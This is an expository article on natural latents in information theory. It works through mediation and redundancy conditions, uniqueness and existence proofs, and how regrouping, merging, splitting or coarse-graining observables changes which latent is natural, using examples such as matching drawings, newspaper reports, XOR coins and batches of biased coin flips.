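# How natural latents depend on the choice and grouping of observables

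## What is a natural latent, and where do the observables enter?

A natural latent is a variable that contains all the information that several parts of a system share, and nothing else. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two well-separated chunks of the gas have the same temperature, so measuring either chunk reveals it. Given the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk is no further help in predicting the other.

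Natural latents are part of an attempt to explain why different minds so often arrive at the same concepts. This is puzzling because two models can make identical predictions and have nothing in common internally, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) start from this problem and note that concepts seem to converge anyway. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must do most of the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. Wentworth and Lorell looked for a mathematical condition under which one agent can be sure that its concepts will carry over into another agent's model, and they found the natural latent.

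In statistics, a latent is a variable that a modeller adds to a model to explain how the variables in the data, called observables, are related. The observables are written X1, X2 and so on up to Xn, and a latent is usually written Λ. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, an earlier forum post, defines latents very permissively. Given a probability distribution over the observables, any rule that assigns probabilities to Λ for each state of the observables defines a latent. The latent need not be a physical thing hidden behind the data, but a modeller must specify the observables and their joint distribution before adding one.

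### Two pictures with the same green lines

Wentworth and Lorell explain natural latents with an art project. Alice covers a sheet of paper with random green and purple lines. She makes a copy, erases the purple lines from it and sends it to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. Carol has watched Alice draw and wants to predict Bob's picture while memorising as little as possible. She should memorise only the green lines. Alice's purple lines are useless to her because Bob never saw them, but forgetting any of the green ones would make her predictions worse.

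In a tiny version of the project, each picture has one green stroke and one purple stroke, and each stroke lies in either the left or right half of the sheet. A fair coin toss determines G, the position of the green stroke, which is the same in both pictures. A second toss determines P1, the position of Alice's purple stroke, and a third determines P2, the position of Bob's. Alice's picture is then X1 = (G, P1) and Bob's is X2 = (G, P2).

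The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain it is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log2 P(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Alice's picture has four equally likely forms, as does Bob's, so H(X1) = H(X2) = 2 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. It is zero exactly when X determines Y. Someone who has seen Alice's picture still doesn't know where Bob put his purple stroke, so H(X2 | X1) = 1 bit.

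Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X1; X2) = H(X2) − H(X2 | X1). For the two pictures it is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, and that bit is the position of the green stroke. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Conditional mutual information, I(X1; X2 | Λ), is the information that X1 and X2 still share, on average, once Λ is known. When it is zero, X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. The two pictures are independent given G, since only the purple strokes are still unknown and separate coin flips determined their positions.

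### Mediation and redundancy

A latent satisfies *mediation* if the observables are independent of one another given the latent:

P(X1, ..., Xn | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × ... × P(Xn | Λ)

Such a latent is a mediator. It has to contain everything that the observables share, because anything it left out would still connect them.

A latent satisfies *strong redundancy* if each observable alone determines it, that is, if there are functions f1, ..., fn with Λ = f1(X1) = ... = fn(Xn). Such a latent excludes any information found in only one observable. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

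The green stroke satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Alice's whole picture, used as a latent, satisfies mediation, because once Carol knows X1, nothing about it remains uncertain, so it can't be correlated with anything. But it fails redundancy, because Bob's picture doesn't reveal Alice's purple stroke. A constant, such as the number 7, satisfies redundancy, because either picture trivially determines it, but it fails mediation, because it doesn't explain why the green strokes match.

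Real data rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell define an error, in bits, for each. The redundancy error for an observable Xi is H(Λ | Xi), the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing that observable. The mediation error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the true probability distribution is from the one that would hold if the observables were independent given Λ. With two observables, it is I(X1; X2 | Λ). In the tiny art project, Alice's whole picture has a mediation error of 0 and a redundancy error of 1 bit with respect to Bob's picture. The constant has a mediation error of 1 bit and no redundancy error.

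The *weak redundancy* condition requires only that the latent can be worked out when any one observable is missing. Its error for each i is H(Λ | all observables except Xi). With two observables, weak and strong redundancy are the same, since leaving one out leaves just the other. With three or more, strong redundancy implies weak redundancy, but not the reverse. A commenter under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* places both in a family of conditions that differ in how many observables are needed to work out the latent.

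The two conditions are easy to confuse. Wentworth and Lorell's formal definition uses the strong one, but one of their examples is a die of unknown bias, rolled 1,000 times, for which they argue that any 999 rolls give about the same estimate of the bias. This example satisfies only weak redundancy, because a single roll gives very little information about the bias. They then recommend treating the rolls as two observables of 500 rolls each, which they say gives much better error bounds. With only two observables, the strong and weak conditions are the same.

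The older posts allowed a latent to contain randomness of its own. They required that X1 and X2 each add nothing to what the other already reveals about Λ, rather than that each determine Λ. The green stroke together with an unseen coin toss would pass this "stochastic" test and fail the "deterministic" one above. If the conditions hold exactly, the difference is harmless, because one can remove the noise and keep the rest. It turned out to be hard to settle whether something similar works when they hold only approximately. *$500 Bounty Problem* offered money for a proof in April 2025. A proof posted that August had an invalid step, and a note at the top of that post now points to a new proof, dated August 2026. The results below use the deterministic version and don't depend on the answer to that question.

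### Why there is only one

Given the observables, all natural latents carry the same information. With two observables the proof takes a few lines.

Let M be any mediator, so that X1 and X2 are independent given M. Let Λ be any latent that satisfies redundancy, so that Λ = f1(X1) and Λ = f2(X2). Applying a function to each variable preserves their independence, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are also independent given M. Since both equal Λ, Λ is independent of itself given M.

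Only a constant can be independent of itself. If Λ equals v with probability p, then the probability that Λ equals v and Λ equals v is also p, but independence requires it to be p × p. So p = p², which means p is 0 or 1 for every v. Λ therefore has only one possible value once the value of M is given, so M determines Λ.

Suppose Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents over X1 and X2. Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant, so Λ determines Λ′. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, Λ′ determines Λ. Each is therefore a relabelling of the other. For example, one might record the green stroke as "left" and the other as "not right".

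The proof survives approximation. The uncertainty H(Λ | M) splits into a part that X1 would remove and a part that would remain even with X1 in hand:

H(Λ | M) = I(Λ; X1 | M) + H(Λ | M, X1)

The second term is at most H(Λ | X1). The first is at most the information that X1 shares with X2 and Λ together, given M, which is I(X1; X2 | M) + I(X1; Λ | M, X2), and the last piece of that is at most H(Λ | X2). Altogether:

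H(Λ | M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) + H(Λ | X1) + H(Λ | X2)

That is the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors, the bound Wentworth and Lorell prove by a graphical method. Their theorem covers any number of observables, but a reply under the forum version of *Natural Latents* confirms that redundancy only has to hold over two of them. One is not enough because the argument needs two separate ways to recover Λ.

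They consider a coin of unknown bias, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, notes the median, which here is the majority outcome, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all from coins close to fair. So the bias must determine the median to within 0.058 bits, or 0.12 bits if one uses the larger redundancy error twice, as their general formula does. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, which is within both bounds.

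The same theorem gives a sense in which a natural latent contains "all and only" the shared information. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every mediator determines it, and the largest redundant latent, because it determines all the others. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* illustrates this with 2,000 rolls of a die. The die's bias is the smallest summary of what the first 1,000 rolls reveal about the second 1,000, and the most that someone could work out from either thousand separately.

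### When a natural latent exists

Uniqueness does not guarantee that a natural latent exists. If Λ is natural over X1 and X2, then f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1. This is a deterministic constraint between the observables, so some feature of one always matches some feature of the other. By mediation, X1 and X2 are also independent given the value of that feature. Conversely, if two observables are independent given the value of such a constraint, that value satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them.

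*$500 Bounty Problem* turns this into a picture. Write the joint probabilities as a table, with a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2. An exact natural latent exists when the rows and columns can be arranged so that all the probability falls into separate blocks, with X1 and X2 independent inside each block. The latent is the label of the block. For the tiny art project the table looks like this, with the green stroke's position first and the purple stroke's second:

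| Alice's picture | Bob: left, left | Bob: left, right | Bob: right, left | Bob: right, right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| left, left | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| left, right | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| right, left | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| right, right | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The two blocks are "green on the left" and "green on the right".

If a single block covers the whole table, the observables are independent. The natural latent is then a constant, called the trivial latent. It counts as natural because the observables share no information for it to capture.

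Without the zeros, there may be no exact natural latent, even when the observables have a lot in common. Suppose X1 is a fair coin toss and X2 is a copy of it that is wrong one time in ten, so all four combinations of values can occur. Since X1 = 0 can occur with either value of X2, f2 must give the same output for both, and any redundant latent is therefore a constant. A constant would be a mediator only if the two bits were independent, but they share about 0.53 bits of information, so no exact natural latent exists. The constant has a mediation error of 0.53 bits. Using X1 itself as the latent gives no mediation error but a redundancy error of 0.47 bits.

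Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting cases in practice are usually approximate, so any claim that a latent is natural has to state how large the errors are. With a large enough tolerance, every distribution has a natural latent, as a reply under *$500 Bounty Problem* points out, and the notion becomes trivial.

When an exact natural latent does exist over two observables, its entropy equals their mutual information. Because X1 determines Λ, adding Λ to X1 adds nothing, and so

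I(X1; X2) = I(X1, Λ; X2) = I(Λ; X2) + I(X1; X2 | Λ)

The last term is zero because Λ is a mediator, and the term before it is H(Λ) because X2 determines Λ. Hence H(Λ) = I(X1; X2), which is 1 bit in the table above. In general, a redundant latent has entropy of at most I(X1; X2), and a mediator has at least that much. The noisy copy is an example with a gap between the two.

### Translation between two agents

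The main result of the 2025 paper concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. The two models assign the same probabilities to the observables X1 and X2 but may contain different latents. Each agent's latent is a mediator under that agent's own model, so it fully explains why X1 and X2 are related. The theorem is that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

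If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it by the uniqueness argument, because his latent is a mediator and every mediator determines a natural latent. Conversely, suppose Alice is guaranteed that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever mediator he uses. He could use X1, which trivially mediates between X1 and X2, so X1 must determine her latent. He could also use X2, so X2 must determine it too. Her latent therefore satisfies redundancy, and since it is a mediator by assumption, it is natural.

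That assumption is necessary. A commenter on the forum version of *Natural Latents* notes that without it, Alice could use a constant as her latent, which is a function of anything Bob might have but tells her nothing. Translation is also guaranteed in only one direction. If Bob's latent is all of X1, Alice's latent is a function of his, but his is generally not a function of hers. Translation in both directions requires both latents to be natural.

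All of this depends on a premise that Wentworth and Lorell flag as crucial, that the agents "can agree (or converge) on *some* way to break up X" into the observables X1 and X2. The agents need the same X1, the same X2 and the same probabilities for both, but they need not agree about everything else they observe. The results can fail when the probabilities match only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X1 and X2 as separate in space or time, but the proofs don't require this, so X1 and X2 can be any two random variables.

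The art project shows how much the natural latent depends on this premise. If each sheet is one observable, the natural latent is the position of the green stroke, with an entropy of 1 bit. If one observable is all the green ink on both sheets and the other is all the purple ink, the observables are independent, because separate coin flips determined the positions of the two colours. The natural latent is then trivial, with an entropy of 0. If one observable is the left halves of both sheets and the other is the right halves, each determines the other completely, because a stroke missing from the left half of a sheet must be on the right. The natural latent is then the position of every stroke, with an entropy of 3 bits.

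All three divisions use the same ink with the same probabilities, and each has an exact latent that is unique for that division. Two agents who both divide by sheet are guaranteed that the green stroke will translate, while an agent who divides by colour has only a constant. The theorem fixes the latent for a given division, but it gives no reason to divide by sheet rather than by colour or by half. A critic of the theory objected to this dependence on the choice of variables in 2023.

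## Which changes to the observables keep a natural latent, and which destroy it?

Going from sheets to colours in the art project changes the whole division at once, so it is hard to see which part of the change damaged the natural latent. Smaller steps are easier to follow. We can rewrite one observable in another code, merge two, split one, drop one, add one, or coarse-grain one (replace it with a less detailed version). Most of these steps change the mediation error and the redundancy error in a known direction.

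For any number of observables, the mediation error is the conditional total correlation:

TC(X1; ...; Xn | Λ) = H(X1 | Λ) + ... + H(Xn | Λ) − H(X1, ..., Xn | Λ)

The total correlation given the latent is the sum of the observables' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, all conditioned on the latent. With two observables it is I(X1; X2 | Λ), as before. Austin (2018), in *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures*, proves rules for how total correlation changes when observables are merged, dropped or coarse-grained. Most of the proofs concern total correlation without a latent, but Austin also shows that the conditional version is an average of the ordinary one over the latent's values, so the rules carry over. The mediation rules below rest on those proofs. The redundancy rules, the worked examples and the equivalence proof are this text's own derivations from the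 definitions. Redundancy means the strong form unless the weak form is named, and the redundancy error is the largest H(Λ | Xi) among the observables.

### Re-encoding, merging and splitting

A natural latent stays natural when one observable is rewritten without loss. If Alice sends a photographic negative of her picture, anyone can recover the original from it, so every entropy in the two conditions stays the same. The forum post *a visual guide to natural latents* shows this with a grid of probabilities, on which the values of a natural latent appear as coloured blocks. Relabelling the rows and columns scatters the colours across the grid, but the latent still satisfies both conditions exactly. The rewriting has to apply to one observable at a time, because computing new variables from several observables at once can change much more.

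Merging never makes either error worse. Suppose X1 and X2 become one block. The joint entropy in the formula stays the same, because the observables still contain the same information between them. The only difference is that H(X1, X2 | Λ) replaces H(X1 | Λ) + H(X2 | Λ), so the mediation error falls by

H(X1 | Λ) + H(X2 | Λ) − H(X1, X2 | Λ) = I(X1; X2 | Λ)

which is never negative. The latent no longer has to account for anything that X1 and X2 share only with each other. Austin proves the general rule, in which the error falls by exactly the total correlation inside each block. The order of the mergers makes no difference. That follows from an older theorem by Watanabe, which *The Design of Global Correlation Quantifiers and Continuous Notions of Statistical Sufficiency* (2019) restates: however one divides a set of variables into subsets and sub-subsets, the correlations at the branching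 points add up to the same total.

Wentworth and Lorell have a graphical rule that gives the inequality but not the exact difference between the two errors. If the single observables are independent given the latent under some distribution, the blocks are too, so the error for the blocks can't be larger than the error for the single observables.

Merging observables also preserves redundancy. A block contains everything its members contained, so H(Λ | X1, X2) is no larger than H(Λ | X1) or H(Λ | X2). An exact natural latent therefore stays natural after any merger that leaves at least two blocks. With a single block, every function of the observables satisfies both conditions, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply.

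The same arithmetic appears in *The Locality Gap* (Churilov, 2026), which considers the work needed to erase a set of physical records. A machine that can handle only one block of records at a time needs extra work proportional to the total correlation between the blocks. Merging two blocks reduces this extra work in proportion to their mutual information. If the machine also has access to the identity of the event the records describe, the reduction is proportional to the two blocks' mutual information given that event. This is the merging rule above, with the event as the latent.

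Splitting an observable reverses a merge, so it can only raise the errors or leave them unchanged. The mediation error rises by the information the pieces share given the latent, and each piece must now reveal the latent on its own. Suppose we split Alice's picture in the art project into its green stroke and its purple stroke, so that the observables are G, P1 and (G, P2). A redundant latent would have to be a function of G and also of P1, and since those are independent, it must be constant. But Alice's green stroke matches Bob's, so the observables aren't independent given a constant, and there is no natural latent. The green stroke would have remained a natural latent if each piece of Alice's picture had shown it and the pieces had nothing else in common.

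Splitting an observable can't create a natural latent or replace one with another. Merging the pieces again preserves any latent that is natural over them, so that latent must have been the natural latent before the split.

### Dropping and adding

Dropping an observable is as harmless as merging. Austin proves that the mediation error falls by the information the dropped observable shared with the others given the latent. Dropping it also removes one redundancy requirement. An exact natural latent stays exact as long as at least two observables remain.

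When an observable is added, a latent stays natural only if mediation and redundancy still hold with the new observable included. In *natural latents the concepts*, one example of a natural latent is a summary of the general properties of dogs, with individual dogs as the observables. Adding an unrelated dog keeps the latent natural, because that dog reveals the same general properties. Adding a cat would break redundancy, because a cat doesn't reveal what is peculiar to dogs. Adding a littermate of one of the dogs would break mediation, because the two siblings resemble each other in ways that the general properties of dogs don't explain.

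In the exact case, adding an observable either keeps the old natural latent or leaves none. For example, adding a cat to a set of dogs can't shrink the latent from the properties of dogs to the properties of mammals, because the properties of mammals would leave the dogs correlated with one another and so are not a mediator. No other latent works either. Any latent that was natural over the dogs and the cat together would stay natural after someone dropped the cat, so it would have to be the summary of dogs, which the cat doesn't reveal. By the same reasoning, dropping an observable can make a natural latent appear where there was none.

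### Coarse-graining

Coarse-graining is less predictable because it can lower the mediation error while raising the redundancy error. Suppose g(X1) replaces X1, where g throws away some detail. Austin proves that replacing each variable with a function of itself never raises total correlation, so the mediation error of a given latent can't rise. But H(Λ | g(X1)) is at least as large as H(Λ | X1), so the redundancy error can't fall.

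If Alice erases her purple stroke, the green stroke is still the natural latent. If she erases the green stroke instead, the pictures become independent and the natural latent becomes trivial.

Removing part of the shared information from one observable can shrink a natural latent or destroy it. Suppose the green stroke can lie in any quarter of the sheet, so its position carries 2 bits, and Alice's picture shows only whether it is on the left or the right. The natural latent of her picture and Bob's is then the half of the sheet containing the stroke, which carries 1 bit. Now suppose Carol has a third picture, with the exact position of the green stroke and a purple stroke of her own. A redundant latent can't contain more than the half, because that is all Alice's picture shows about the green stroke. But Bob's and Carol's pictures still share the other bit of the position, so the half is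 not a mediator, and the three pictures have no natural latent.

Even with two observables, coarse-graining one of them can leave no exact natural latent. Suppose that, in the version with two positions, Alice's purple stroke falls on the right only one time in ten. She replaces her picture with a single bit that records the side of the green stroke, flipped whenever the purple stroke is on the right. Her bit is then a copy of G that is wrong one time in ten, and a noisy copy of this kind has no exact natural latent with the original.

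Coarse-graining can also create a natural latent by discarding a leftover correlation. Suppose Alice's purple stroke is again a fair coin toss, but Bob looks at it and puts his own on the same side nine times out of ten. The green strokes still match exactly. The two pictures share about 1.53 bits of information, one from the green strokes and 0.53 from the purple.

For any two variables, there is a largest variable that each of them determines. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) explains that this common variable is unique up to relabelling and that every other variable both determine is a function of it. Its entropy is called the Gács–Körner common information. *Efficient Coding for Multi-source Networks using Gács-Körner Common Information* (2016) shows that this entropy equals the mutual information exactly when the two variables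 are independent given their common variable, which is the condition for a natural latent.

For Alice and the peeking Bob, the common variable is the green stroke. Its entropy is 1 bit, 0.53 bits less than the mutual information, so there is no exact natural latent. If Alice erases her purple stroke, the mutual information drops to 1 bit, so the green stroke becomes a natural latent even though it hasn't changed. Erasing Bob's purple stroke instead has the same effect.

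The monograph *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) adds a third quantity, Wyner's common information, which is the least information a mediator can carry about the two variables. All three are equal under the same condition, so the largest redundant latent and the smallest mediator carry the same amount of information about the variables exactly when a natural latent exists.

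The effects of the six changes are as follows. The rows for merging and dropping assume that at least two observables remain.

| Change | Mediation error | Strong redundancy error | Effect on an exact natural latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-encoding one observable without loss | Same | Same | It stays |
| Merging two | Falls or stays the same | Falls or stays the same | It stays; if there was none, one may appear |
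| Dropping one | Falls or stays the same | Falls or stays the same | It stays; if there was none, one may appear |
| Adding one | Rises or stays the same | Rises or stays the same | It stays or vanishes; none can appear |
| Coarse-graining one | Falls or stays the same | Rises or stays the same | It may stay, shrink or vanish; if there was none, one may appear |
| Splitting one | Rises or stays the same | Rises or stays the same | It stays or vanishes; none can appear |

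Merging observables never replaces one natural latent with a different one, so two groupings of the same observables can have different natural latents only if neither can be made by merging the other's blocks. The groupings of the four strokes by sheet and by colour are an example. Getting from sheets to colours means splitting the sheets into single strokes, which have no natural latent, and then merging the strokes by colour.

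### Two newspapers and two matches

Suppose two newspapers accurately report the results of the same two football matches. Let A be the result of the first match and B the result of the second. A and B are independent, and each is a win or a loss for the home side with equal probability. One newspaper reports X1 = A and X3 = B, and the other reports X2 = A and X4 = B.

There is no natural latent over the four separate reports. A redundant latent would have to be a function of A alone and also a function of B alone, so it would be a constant. A constant doesn't explain why X1 matches X2 or why X3 matches X4, so the mediation error is 4 − 2 = 2 bits.

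Every way of sorting the reports into two piles, however, gives an exact natural latent:

| The two piles | Natural latent | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | A constant | 0 bits |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | A and B | 2 bits |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | A and B | 2 bits |
| {1} and {2, 3, 4} | A | 1 bit |
| {2} and {1, 3, 4} | A | 1 bit |
| {3} and {1, 2, 4} | B | 1 bit |
| {4} and {1, 2, 3} | B | 1 bit |

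Sorting by match puts everything about A in one pile and everything about B in the other, so the piles are independent. Sorting by newspaper puts both results in each pile, and the latent is the pair of results. If one pile holds only the first report and the other holds the remaining three, the piles have only A in common. In each case the latent's entropy equals the mutual information between the piles, as it must for an exact natural latent over two observables.

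Grouping the four reports into three piles never gives a natural latent. Whichever two reports someone merges, one pile contains only A and another contains only B. A redundant latent must therefore be constant, so it can't account for the match that remains between some of the piles.

Two people can agree about every report and still find different latents if one files the reports by match and the other files them by newspaper. Each latent captures all and only what that person's two piles share, which is nothing when the piles are sorted by match and both results when they are sorted by newspaper. More data would not resolve this difference, because the two people already agree about the data.

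The latents in the table are related, since anyone who knows both results can work out all the others. In other cases, latents can be less closely related.

### Two coins and a note

Two people each toss a fair coin, and a third person writes down 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. In symbols, X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, and X3 = X1 XOR X2 (exclusive or). Any two of the three variables are independent, so knowing X3 alone doesn't help anyone guess X1. But any two together determine the third.

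*Information-theoretical analysis of the statistical dependencies among three variables* (2015) shows that this distribution has the maximum possible triple interaction, a measure of dependence among three variables that their pairs don't account for. The only other distribution with this maximum is the same one with the note inverted.

The three separate variables have no natural latent. Only a constant is redundant, because X1 and X2 are independent. But the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, so a constant is not a mediator.

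Merging any two variables produces a natural latent. If the coins form one block and the note forms the other, X3 can be computed from either block, because the coins determine the note. Given X3, the note has no uncertainty left, so the blocks are independent and X3 is the natural latent. Similarly, if the first coin and the note form a block, they determine the second coin and the natural latent is X2, while merging the second coin with the note gives X1.

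Each latent is exact and carries 1 bit of information, and any two of them are independent. If three agents each merged a different pair of observables, they would have three different concepts, and learning the value of one agent's latent would tell another agent nothing about its own.

The newspapers and the coins fail for opposite reasons. The newspapers contain perfect copies, but no result has a copy in every report, while the coins contain no copies until someone merges two of the variables. A score from Churilov shows the difference. It adds up the information that each block carries separately about some event, subtracts the information that the blocks carry together, and divides by the entropy of the event. For the result A and its two reports, the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the maximum for two blocks. For the note and the two coins, it is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, the minimum for any number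 of blocks.

### When one latent serves every grouping

In both examples, every grouping into two blocks has a natural latent, but the separate observables have none because the latents differ from one grouping to another. For three or more observables, an exact natural latent exists over the separate observables if and only if every grouping into two blocks has the same natural latent, up to relabelling.

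If a latent is natural over the individual observables, it stays natural however they are merged into two blocks. Each two-block grouping has only one natural latent, so every such grouping has the same one.

Conversely, suppose a single latent Λ is natural over every grouping of the observables into two blocks. One such grouping has X1 alone in one block and the rest in the other, so by redundancy X1 determines Λ. The same argument applies to every other observable, so each one alone determines Λ, which is strong redundancy.

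Mediation takes one more step. In the grouping that sets X1 against the rest, X1 is independent of all the others together, given Λ:

P(X1, ..., Xn | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2, ..., Xn | Λ)

In the next grouping, X2 is independent of all the other observables given Λ, and so of X3 to Xn. The last factor, P(X2, ..., Xn | Λ), then splits into P(X2 | Λ) × P(X3, ..., Xn | Λ). Repeating this for each remaining observable gives P(X1 | Λ) × ... × P(Xn | Λ). Λ therefore mediates between the single observables, so it is natural over them.

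The proof uses only the groupings that separate one observable from the rest. Twenty observables can be split into two blocks in 524,287 ways, but only those 20 groupings need checking. If they all have the same natural latent, so do the others. In the newspaper example, the four groupings of this kind give A, A, B and B, and this disagreement is enough to show that the separate reports have no natural latent.

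These latents can agree only on information that each separate observable, however small, contains in full.

The result also holds approximately, but the bound on the mediation error grows with the number of observables, n. Suppose a fixed latent has errors of at most ε bits in every grouping that separates one observable from the rest. Then its redundancy error over the single observables is also at most ε, and its mediation error is at most (n − 1)ε, by a bound that Austin proves for total correlation. With 1,000 observables, an error of 0.001 bits in each grouping could therefore add up to a mediation error of nearly 1 bit. Conversely, the errors in any grouping are no larger than the errors over the single observables.

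If the groupings have latents that agree only approximately, replacing one latent Λ with another Λ′ adds at most H(Λ | Λ′) + H(Λ′ | Λ) to either error. This bound is zero when each latent determines the other. For the coins and the note, it is 2 bits for any two of the latents, which is too large to be useful.

### Merging under weak redundancy

Both examples would have a natural latent over the separate observables under weak redundancy, which requires only that the latent can still be recovered after any one observable is lost. In the coin example, any two of the three variables determine the third, so the whole state, which contains 2 bits, satisfies weak redundancy. It is also a mediator, because nothing remains uncertain once it is given. The whole state of the newspapers also meets both conditions, since a lost report can be recovered from the other newspaper, which has the same result.

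These natural latents are rather unhelpful as summaries because they repeat everything in the observables. Under weak redundancy, a latent that is natural over the separate observables can stop being natural when observables are merged.

This is because losing a block means losing all its members at once, which leaves fewer observables than before, so the uncertainty about the latent can only rise or stay the same. Merging still lowers the mediation error, but it can now raise the redundancy error. Adding and splitting observables can break strong redundancy, but they can only reduce the weak redundancy error or leave it unchanged.

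In the newspaper example, merging reports removes information from the latent even though the reports themselves don't change. Over the four separate reports, the weakly redundant natural latent is A and B together, which carries 2 bits. Merging the two reports of the first match puts every copy of A in one block. Dropping that block loses A, so A can no longer be part of the latent. The latent is then B alone, which carries 1 bit and appears in both of the other reports. Merging those two reports as well leaves two independent blocks and a trivial latent.

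The same thing happens when a block holds nearly all the evidence rather than all of it. Suppose nine newspapers report the result of a match that either team was equally likely to win, and each gets it wrong one time in ten, independently of the others. The true result is an exact mediator. Any eight of the reports leave only about 0.008 bits of uncertainty about it, so it nearly satisfies weak redundancy. If we merge eight of the reports into one block and leave the ninth by itself, losing the large block leaves only one report, and the uncertainty rises to 0.47 bits.

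A more even division does much less harm. With four reports in one block and five in the other, losing the larger block leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty. That is ten times the weak redundancy error of the nine separate reports, but only a sixth of their strong redundancy error. The strong error is 0.47 bits because the result must be recoverable from each report alone. With only two blocks, the weak and strong conditions are the same, so merging the reports into two blocks raises the weak error and lowers the strong one until they are equal. The size of this shared error depends on how evenly the blocks divide the evidence.

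## Why can a latent appear when observables are put into larger batches?

The newspapers reported a result with only two possible values, but the usual examples of natural latents involve a continuous quantity, such as a coin's bias (its probability of landing heads). Wentworth and Lorell say that two flips of a coin of unknown bias have no latent that is natural to a good approximation, because two flips provide too little data to identify the bias. But they accept the bias as a natural latent over two batches of 500 flips.

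Three individual flips of a coin with unknown bias have no natural latent. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation, but it fails redundancy because a single flip reveals very little about it. Any other candidate must be recoverable from the first flip alone. That flip has only two possible values, so the candidate must be the first flip itself, perhaps relabeled. The first flip fails redundancy because the other two don't reveal it. It also fails mediation, since the other two both depend on the bias and so remain correlated once the first is known.

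This leaves out the constant, which always satisfies redundancy. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the constant's mediation error over three flips is only 0.21 bits. That is small, but it is also everything the three flips share, so the constant explains none of it. An error in bits therefore means little until we compare it with the amount of information there was to explain. (Figures below that no source is credited with are this text's own calculations, with every bias equally likely beforehand.)

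### The majority in each batch

The majority outcome is nearly redundant between two batches of 1,000 flips, but far less redundant between single flips, where the "majority" is the flip itself. Stanford lecture slides by Piech give the standard rule for updating beliefs about a coin that could have any bias. The new belief is a Beta distribution whose parameters are the number of heads plus one and the number of tails plus one. After one head, the chance of another is therefore 2/3, so the second flip still has 0.918 bits of uncertainty, only slightly less than the 1 bit it had before.

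For batches of 1,000 flips, Wentworth and Lorell only need to track the number of heads, because the order of the flips gives no further information about the bias. Before any flips are observed, every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. For each possible number of heads in the second batch, their script computes the probability that the first batch has at least 500 heads, and from that the uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The average of this uncertainty over the second batch's possible counts is the 0.058 bits given earlier.

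A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the majority is substantially uncertain only for coins within that distance of fair. These make up about 6% of all coins, and each has roughly 1 bit of uncertainty, which gives about 0.06 bits overall. The width of this range is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so the overall uncertainty is about 0.18 bits for batches of 100 and 0.018 bits for batches of 10,000.

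The majority is redundant, but it isn't a natural latent because it doesn't mediate between the batches. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that does so 95% of the time will both produce a majority of heads. If the first batch has 950 heads, the second will probably have about 950 too, which the majority alone doesn't explain. The two batches share about 3.88 bits of information, of which 2.93 remain once the majority is known.

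### The bias itself

The bias is an exact mediator for batches of any size, so we only need to check its redundancy. The usual redundancy error, H(Λ | X1), is infinite because the bias has infinitely many decimal places and no finite number of flips determines them all. *$500 Bounty Problem* gives a "stochastic" version of the condition alongside the deterministic one. Its error is finite and equals I(Λ; X2 | X1), the information that a second batch adds about the bias once the first is known.

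| Flips in each batch | Information the batches share | Information both give about the bias | Part that only the second batch adds | Added part as a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.08 bits | 0.48 bits | 0.20 bits | 41% |
| 10 | 0.81 bits | 1.66 bits | 0.42 bits | 26% |
| 100 | 2.25 bits | 3.23 bits | 0.49 bits | 15% |
| 1,000 | 3.88 bits | 4.88 bits | 0.50 bits | 10% |

As the batches get larger, the redundancy error rises in bits and levels off at half a bit, but it falls as a share of the information the flips provide about the bias.

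The forum post *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* derives the same limit for two long runs of a biased die. The second run doubles the amount of data, which halves the variance of the estimated bias and so adds ½ log2 2, or half a bit, of information about it. This holds however long the runs already were. The post models the die with a single unknown probability, but an ordinary die has five that can vary freely (the sixth follows from the others), so the error for its full bias approaches 2.5 bits.

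Two batches of 1,000 flips contain far more data than two single flips, so the rise doesn't contradict the rule that merging never makes an error worse. A fair comparison starts with the same 2,000 flips, each treated as a separate observable. One flip provides only 0.28 of the 4.88 bits available about the bias, so the redundancy error is 4.60 bits. Merging the flips into two batches reduces the error to 0.50 bits.

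*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives a similar example with 24 noisy measurements of one hidden number. When each measurement is a separate observable, the hidden number has a strong redundancy error of 2.14 bits. A theorem in the post also shows that no latent over the separate measurements can have both errors below about 0.13 bits. Grouping the measurements into two batches of 12 reduces the hidden number's redundancy error to 0.49 bits.

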